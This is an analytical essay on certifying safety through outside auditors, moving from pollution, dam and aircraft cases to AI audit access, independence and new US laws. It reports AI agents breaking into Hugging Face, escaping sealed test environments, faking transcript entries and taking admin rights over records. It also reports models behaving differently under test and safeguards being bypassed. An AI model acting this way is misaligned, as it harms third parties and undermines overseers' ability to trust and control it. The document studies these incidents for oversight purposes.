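American nuclear operators must seek approval for any change that makes a malfunction with a new kind of result possible. A similar rule would have drawn attention to Boeing's MCAS software, but only if Boeing had described it accurately. Good Morning America reported that the House committee found Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its status as a "new system" to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

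The FAA approved the aircraft, but under a programme required by Congress it delegated some of the checking to Boeing's own employees, so this was not third-party certification. Those employees had duties to the regulator but depended on Boeing alone for their salaries, whereas an audit team in Gujarat could have up to 15 clients a year.

Giving certification work back to the FAA would not have fully solved the problem. The agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee's final report blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's chairman, Peter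 DeFazio, said the aircraft had been "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. The FAA's head rejected the claim that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve.

### Who pays, and who chooses

The client usually both pays the certifier and chooses it, so people often treat these as one problem, but a government could separate them. A mine might pay a fixed fee into a pool and still choose which firm receives the money. The firm would then earn the same fee whatever it reported about the dam this year, but it would still want the mine to choose it next year.

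Choice matters even if most certifiers are honest. Suppose a dam is unsafe, and each qualified firm would refuse to certify it with a probability of 80%. If the regulator assigns one firm, the mine has a 20% chance of getting a certificate. If the mine can approach five firms in turn, and they judge independently, its chance is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The public sees the signed certificate but not the refusals. Something like this may have happened at Brumadinho. Prosecutors say that other certifiers had already identified risks at the dam, and the SEC accused Vale of removing uncooperative auditors.

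Rotation is a common remedy, because an auditor who must soon give up a client has less future business to protect. Gujarat's ordinary system already had a three-year limit, yet auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. A plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Random assignment prevents this, and the Gujarat trial is good evidence that it works as part of a package of reforms. A cheaper remedy would be to make clients disclose every certifier they approached and why each one left, but nobody appears to have tested this.

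Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake with the company it was rating. This suggests that payment affects judgement, although the agencies may have differed in other ways.

The Gujarat package was cheap enough to be practical. Duflo and colleagues put its gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. A central pool with random assignment would be harder to run for dams, or for AI systems whose developers now hire their own evaluators, because fewer firms can do the work. An auditor may also need months to understand a complicated client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such clients for longer than a year. But a longer assignment also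 gives the auditor and client more time to collude.

### Missing information and weak standards

Removing the conflict of interest would not help a certifier who has been given false data. In Gujarat, even the reformed audits took place on dates arranged in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced and taking their own samples. A dam certifier could drill its own samples and send them to a laboratory the mine did not choose. Where the certifier must rely on the client's records, the law can punish the client for hiding them. Vale paid a financial penalty in the SEC case, but it came four years after the collapse and was for deceiving investors, so it is little evidence that such penalties keep certifiers well informed.

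An honest and well-informed certifier can still sign a worthless certificate if the standard is too weak or too vague. TÜV SÜD and the claimants disagree about whether the dam was safe and also about whether the company met the applicable standard. A regulator can at least set the minimum factor of safety in advance, so that engineers can't choose it after calculating the dam's actual factor.

A numerical limit does not guarantee honest reports. In Gujarat, the limit for dust and soot was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors falsely reported readings just under it. But because the limit and the measurement method were both fixed, the colleges could repeat the measurement and show that a report was false. If the limit had been "acceptable dust", each auditor could have defended almost any reading.

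Repeating the work is harder when the certificate depends on a judgement about an unusual structure. A second engineer can rerun the calculation for a dam, but may reasonably choose different values for the strength of the tailings, so a disagreement would not prove that the first engineer lied. The people who repeat the work can also become corrupt. Duflo and colleagues warn that, over more than two years, those repeating the measurements might have begun to collude with the auditors.

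### Are reputation and liability enough?

Some would argue that regulators need none of these arrangements, because a large certifier would be foolish to sign a false certificate for one client's fee. Its signature is valuable only if people trust it, so it would risk losing all its other clients. The victims could also sue the firm, and the state could prosecute its engineers and take away their licences.

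There is some truth in this. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices, even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms than in those with many small firms. The certifiers who raised concerns about Brumadinho were presumably protecting their reputations, licences or consciences. A list of disasters also makes certifiers look worse than they are, because cases in which a certifier refuses to sign and nothing collapses rarely make the news.

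Still, many auditors in Gujarat could attract more business by being known for leniency, at least until the regulator began to repeat the measurements. Their customers were the plants, many of which wanted a lenient report at a low price, not the neighbours who breathed the dust and would have valued an accurate audit.

Liability depends on a harm that may never occur. Imagine a certifier that earns €2 million a year from a mining company and fears losing all of that income if it refuses to certify one dam. Its engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dam will collapse in the next year. If it does, the certifier has a 50% chance of owing €600 million. The expected cost of signing is therefore €300,000, far less than the €2 million it could lose by refusing. A certifier that considered only money would refuse only if the chance of a collapse were above 1 in 150, which would be alarmingly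 high for a dam above people's homes.

Engineers who are personally liable for what they sign risk prison or the loss of their career, and an employer can't bear either for them. This is a good reason to require a named engineer's seal, as the flood rules do. The requirement also gives an engineer under pressure a strong argument for refusing to sign, and gives a licensing board someone to investigate. However, a search found no study that measured whether licensing makes engineers' certificates more truthful.

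The cases suggest that licensing certifiers is not enough to prevent false statements. Gujarat's audit teams needed technical qualifications and could lose their certification, but the regulator barely reviewed their work. TÜV SÜD says qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the stability declarations. If one engineer in a firm refuses to sign, the firm can ask another, much as a client can approach another firm. The threat of losing a licence probably deters more certifiers when someone repeats a random sample of their work, but the Gujarat trial did not separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the repeat checks.

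Fear of liability also does little to prevent sincere mistakes. Boeing had more to lose from a crash than any outside certifier would have had, yet its engineers made faulty assumptions about MCAS. Larger damages might have made Boeing's managers more careful or more open, but people who believe a system is safe don't expect to pay for its failure.

Courts are also slow. In September 2026, an appeal court convicted the mining company Samarco and three of its managers over the collapse of a different tailings dam, at Mariana in Brazil, which had killed 19 people nearly 11 years earlier. Radio Temblor's *Brasil. Condena penal sin precedentes en el caso de Mariana* reports that the court left in place the acquittal of VogBR, an engineering consultancy. Both sides can still appeal. In Gujarat, by contrast, half of the repeat visits to reformed plants took place within ten days of the audit.

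## What must an outside auditor of an AI system be able to see and test?

In Gujarat, the engineers who checked the auditors' work could arrive at a factory unannounced and take their own samples from its chimney. An auditor of an AI model usually sees only what the developer agrees to show, which may be a connection to the model, a few documents and some conversations with staff, but not the training records or models the company has never announced.

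### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know what companies usually allow, but they also stand to benefit from more auditing.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
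|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
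| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data; continuous records of computing use; any relevant process or employee | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections, with several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

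The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered, and checks that the model it tests is the one customers use. But it still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. AAL-4 is for readers who expect cheating, such as a rival government that has signed a treaty.

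Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

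METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did something close to an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without the usual restrictions, and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

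### Which level would the certificate need?

An AAL-1 audit is too weak. An auditor who looks less carefully is more likely to find "no evidence of danger", just as a weaker study is more likely to find "no significant difference". The system may also change after the test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

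AAL-2 is the lowest level that could support a certificate for one deployment and one kind of harm. Even at that level, the certificate would depend on the company's honesty, which is a lot to assume if the company can't sell its product without the certificate.

A claim that covers everything the company does would need AAL-3, because a company can harm outsiders with a model it never releases. In July 2026, OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's products could therefore have truthfully certified them the day before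 the attack.

Models may behave differently when someone is testing them, so a certificate based on behaviour alone can vouch only for behaviour under test.

More access does not always give a more precise answer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from one model to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation. A non-inferiority test would then need more runs to reach the same margin. Access also can't make up for a badly designed experiment. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that AISI complained in 2025 that many tests for scheming by AI models lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In a test of added risk, the control condition is the baseline, which may belong to someone else.

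### Access to the baseline and to usage data

The assurance levels describe access to the company under audit. If the baseline is an open-weight model, the auditor can download it. If it is the company's previous model, the company can supply it, provided it has kept the old safeguards and settings. But if it is a competitor's closed model, the auditor may have only the public version, with its filters on.

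Suppose 30% of amateur attackers would succeed with the new model and 29% with a competitor's. The auditors have full access to the new model but only public access to the competitor's, and their testers reach just 20% with the competitor's model. They will measure an added risk of 10 percentage points when the true figure is 1. This error is unfair to the applicant but safe for everyone else. It would be dangerous to let the applicant supply its own estimate for the competitor's model, because if it claimed 35%, the new model would seem to reduce the risk. The auditor should reject any baseline figure that no independent party can check.

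The auditor also needs to know who uses the system and what they would do without it. Suppose a health chatbot has 20 million users, and its advice seriously injures 5 per million each year. If they used search engines instead, 6 per million would be injured, and if they called a telephone nurse, 1 per million would be.

| Users who would otherwise have called the nurse | Baseline injuries per million | Chatbot injuries per million | Added injuries a year |
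|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 5 | −10 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 5 | +20 |

The auditor cannot learn which row is right by testing the chatbot. Usage records would show how many people ask about their health, but the auditor would have to survey users to learn what the chatbot replaced. A better method would be to launch the chatbot in some regions a few months before others and compare injuries between them. The company would have to agree to that before the launch.

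### How independent is the audit?

An auditor who can see a great deal can still depend on the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The system's operators review their own work | Another team in the same reporting line | An outside organisation that the company hires and pays | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
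| What do the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system? | The same model, safeguards and software | Some software or hosting, with a different version of the model | At most a cloud provider | No trained components; anyone can rerun the key checks |
| Who could alter the records unnoticed? | The audited AI itself | The company or its AI provider | The provider, but only before it commits the record to an outside log | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware |

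The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because a company can get an undeserved good report by exploiting a single weak point. An audit by a regulator's own inspector would still score 0 if the inspector used the company's model to check itself.

The question about tools is the least familiar. Auditors increasingly use AI to read records that are too long for people, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose the company's model and the auditor's each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a fault is

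$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the company's model and the auditor's model each miss 10% of problems, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same problem only 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, both miss it about 5% of the time, so the auditor's model catches only half of what the company's model missed. The 0.44 figure comes from research on nine AI judges from seven model families, which together provided about as much information as two independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that those judges were scoring text and that audits may differ.

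The grade measures independence, not whether the auditor asked sensible questions. Records can also be authentic but incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to state separately what each important record covers and leaves out.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a contractor from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

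Under the grading rubric, the inquiry would score about 2 for control, 0 for tools and 1 for records, so its overall grade would be 0.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR says in *Featured Research* that it follows the same policy with other companies. The money may not matter much, since METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. METR depended more on things that only OpenAI could provide. OpenAI chose the dates and topics that the inquiry covered, which excluded its later loss of control over some of its own infrastructure. It could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues say they could indicate whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

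They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The model missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) observes that the same company made the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it, though OpenAI funded only the computing.

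OpenAI supplied the transcripts and attested that they were unredacted. Agents had faked entries in roughly 7% of them, and as far as METR could tell, all the faked entries were small experiments. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that held the messages, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thought agents were unlikely to have altered the messages but could not rule it out.

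The findings still have some value despite the grade of 0, because people checked some of the evidence themselves and OpenAI had little reason to invent hundreds of misbehaving agents. A shared blind spot does the most damage when an auditor reports that nothing is wrong, and a certificate of no added risk is effectively such a report.

Some of the weaknesses would be easy to reduce. The investigators could have repeated part of the analysis with another developer's open-weight model, run on OpenAI's premises so that no confidential transcripts went to a competitor. More time would also help. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

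### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

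Anthropic first chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, looks more independent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, are the easiest to compare with METR's.

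| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves them in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
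| Exclusions | Customer data, legal advice and, in general, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Assessors can ask to speak to OpenAI employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers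 worry it won't be enough* (2026), noting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The other three assessors have different jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like consulting than auditing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assignment is narrower than what METR had proposed.

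Formal access is of little use if employees are afraid to talk to auditors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

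Outside reviewers have nonetheless published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, METR reported that three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system exposed several new weaknesses.

The embedded programmes could supply much of the evidence for a certificate, but they are not set up to produce one. Apollo, for example, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Neither assessment compares OpenAI's systems with a baseline.

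### Tests that harm outsiders

Testing an AI system can be dangerous in a way that running a flood engineer's model of a river is not. To find out the worst that a system can do, an auditor may have to switch off its safeguards and give it hacking tools, and in 2026 several such tests got out of control.

The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had entered outside organisations' real systems. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its external testing partners had also found model activity outside the intended boundaries of their tests.

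Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It strengthened its test environments and set new requirements for outside testers before letting the tests resume, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

A certification scheme therefore has to count the risk of its own tests. Suppose each round of testing has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a serious break-in, and 20 models need a new round every three months. The chance of at least one break-in during the year is

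$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{80} \approx 15\%$$

The people harmed by a test would be the third parties the certificate is supposed to protect. Auditors can reduce the danger by testing against simulated companies on a network with no outside connection, but the results will then be weaker evidence about real attacks. At a minimum, auditors should have someone watching who can stop the test, and an agreement about who compensates anyone it harms.

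### Why companies limit access

Companies have some good reasons for limiting auditors' access. A criminal who stole a model's weights could run the model without safeguards, and each outsider with access could give thieves another way to reach them. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Privacy law and export controls can also prevent a company from sharing some information.

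Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they might work for a competitor the next year. But the details of how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

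Other industries have ways to share secrets with outsiders. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI auditors, along with laptops owned by the AI company and work on its premises. Anthropic separates METR's embedded team even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic and AISI have also tried software that lets an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

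A company may also want time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) includes this among the principles it reports. The delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for a certificate, the auditor would have to test the system again after the fix.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. A certifier could apply a simpler rule and exclude from the certificate anything the auditor could not examine, whatever the company's reason. A certificate that excluded something essential, such as the safeguards, would not be worth issuing.

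### Too few auditors

Only a few small organisations do this kind of auditing, and one of them, METR, now has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

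Apollo's assignment takes six people four months, or two person-years of work. If the thirteen companies that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 each released four models a year, and each model needed a similar audit, the work would take 104 full-time auditors. Apollo is also examining only one group of risks. A full audit could require specialists in biology, cybersecurity, mental health and privacy, and many people with the right expertise own shares in the companies.

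The shortage makes independence harder to enforce. Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds. Reuters says there was discussion of barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. That would protect trade secrets but leave even fewer people available.

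Few auditors can risk losing access to a leading developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in. One proposal, which Anthropic supports, would have companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund. Companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly, but they could still decide which evaluators to let in.

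Government evaluators don't depend on companies for their income. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But this access also depends on agreements with the companies, so it doesn't earn the highest grade for control unless the government can enforce it.

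## What do today's AI audit laws ask auditors to certify?

None of the main AI audit rules in force or proposed by December 2026 requires an outsider to certify that a deployment adds no risk. Most have the auditor check whether a company followed the law or its own safety plan. The nearest thing to a comparative test is in a European code of practice, but the company applies that test itself and can skip an outside evaluation if it passes.

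### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join before doing certain work. SB 813 creates an optional higher status, the *independent verification organization* (IVO), for auditors who show the state that they know how to assess AI risk. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor.

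AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or carry out these audits from 1 January 2029. The auditor must give the company a report that includes:

- the audit's scope, objectives and results, with the evidence for them;
- ways to fix each deficiency;
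- whether the company adopted and followed its internal safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope;
- anything the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the requirements of the law.

The signed statement is about how the auditor worked. Similarly, under the federal flood-map rule, certifying an analysis means stating that it was performed correctly. But a no-rise certificate also contains a fixed conclusion about the river, and AB 1405 has no equivalent. The list of gaps is valuable because a reader can see whether the auditor tested the safeguards. However, the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, so the people the system might harm may never see it.

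The company can choose and pay its auditor. Auditors may not assess their own work, take on a client if a financial or business interest would impair their judgement, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration, after a warning and a chance to fix the violation, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants answer mainly to their own professional board. Investigations start with a complaint, and the law does not provide for repeating a random sample of audits, a check that the engineering colleges carried out in Gujarat.

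SB 813 gives auditors more freedom over what to assess. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant for independent verification organization (IVO) status must propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. An IVO can charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its pay can't depend on the results. The state must write procedures for suspending IVOs over problems such as misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

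Under SB 813, an IVO does not have to carry out compliance audits. It could propose a non-inferiority test against a named baseline and sign the result. But the law does not require such a test or specify a baseline or tolerance.

### What an audit is worth in court

Early versions of SB 813 would have had private bodies certify the safety of AI models. A certificate would also have protected the developer in court, though the legislature weakened that protection as it revised the bill:

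1. At first, certification gave the developer an *affirmative defence*, meaning that it could avoid liability for an injury by showing that the model was certified at the time.
2. A later version created a *rebuttable presumption* that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person would have had to prove otherwise.
3. In the final law, the fact that an audit has taken place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

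Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine, and the patient sues. Under the first version, the developer could have defeated the claim with its certificate. Under the second, the patient would have needed evidence of carelessness. Now a court can weigh the audit along with the other evidence. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result, so the audit might help the patient if it found a serious fault that the developer ignored. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the clause's exact meaning is unclear.

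The legislature was right to drop the stronger protections. A company that can choose its certifier would have even more reason to look for a lenient one if the certificate also let it defeat lawsuits.

The revisions also changed what a covered audit examines. An earlier version of SB 813 defined the audit as testing whether an AI system meets the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements needed to comply with state law. In the final version, the auditor assesses the company's internal controls. Neither version required a comparison with a baseline. The early drafts required the bodies to ensure "acceptable mitigation of risk", which is an absolute standard.

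### California's next steps

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law. The agency must open the auditor register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. (Mondaq gives the May date for the register in one place and the December date in another.) The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

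Newsom also ordered the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office for its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November. According to Random Lengths News, the report proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

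These proposals are not law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but a search found none that would carry them out.

The agency also recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep AI companies willing to work with them. Assigning auditors would relieve much of that pressure, and it was one of the changes that together reduced false readings in Gujarat. But there are so few qualified auditors that the state might often have only one or two to assign.

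The agency also proposed funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which could discourage thorough audits. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $100,000 to the price of a $1 million audit but only $30,000 to that of a $300,000 audit. A company that could choose how deep an audit to buy would have another reason to choose a shallower one. A levy on revenue or computing power would avoid this.

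The agency also proposed letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat. The state could then quickly stop a model that proved dangerous after passing its audit, as long as the developer still controlled every copy.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only state in this group that has made audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. From 2028, the largest AI developers must have an independent auditor check every year whether they followed their safety plans. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the bill's safety rules, according to LegiPlex. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

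James and Chase Malackowski describe the Illinois requirements in an opinion piece in The Korea Times. They founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they stand to gain from the law. The auditor must

- work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards;
- have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models;
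- share no financial interest with the developer.

There is no licence or register for these auditors, and no board to discipline those who do poor work. The Malackowskis argue that the right profession doesn't exist yet. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written list of controls, but they need to add AI expertise. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and don't usually audit compliance.

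Many of those specialists also have research relationships with the companies. The Malackowskis say the law forbids this, but they describe it as forbidding a shared *financial* interest, which may be narrower. METR, for example, took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach but accepted free use of the company's models. Someone will have to decide whether such an arrangement disqualifies an auditor.

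### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings.

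Under the White House's AI accord, an outside auditor has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

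The controls are meant partly to stop models from hacking third parties' systems. But the company decides what the controls should achieve. If it designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to break into outside networks, and the monitor does catch half, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor operates as intended.

### Certifying a company's management

Companies in any country can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. A company must set an AI policy, identify and address risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, and keep checking and improving its procedures. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the bodies that do the audits, including what their auditors must know about AI.

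The certificate states that the organisation's *management system* meets the standard. It typically lasts three years, with yearly checks. If the organisation stops meeting the standard, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A certification body that does poor work can lose its accreditation.

The standard sets no limit on how much risk an AI system may create. Managers choose the criteria and decide whether to accept the risk that remains. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification, and its models later entered outside organisations' real systems during tests. The certificate may still have been accurate, because a well-managed company can misconfigure a test, but it was not evidence that outsiders were safe.

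Under SB 813, California should, where practicable, let companies reuse audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. Reuse saves money when two audits cover the same records, but the state could wrongly accept a management audit in place of an assessment of what a model can do. Mondaq mentions ISO 42001 audits as candidates for reuse, though someone would first have to check what they leave out.

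### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act by signing and following the EU's code of practice. The code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

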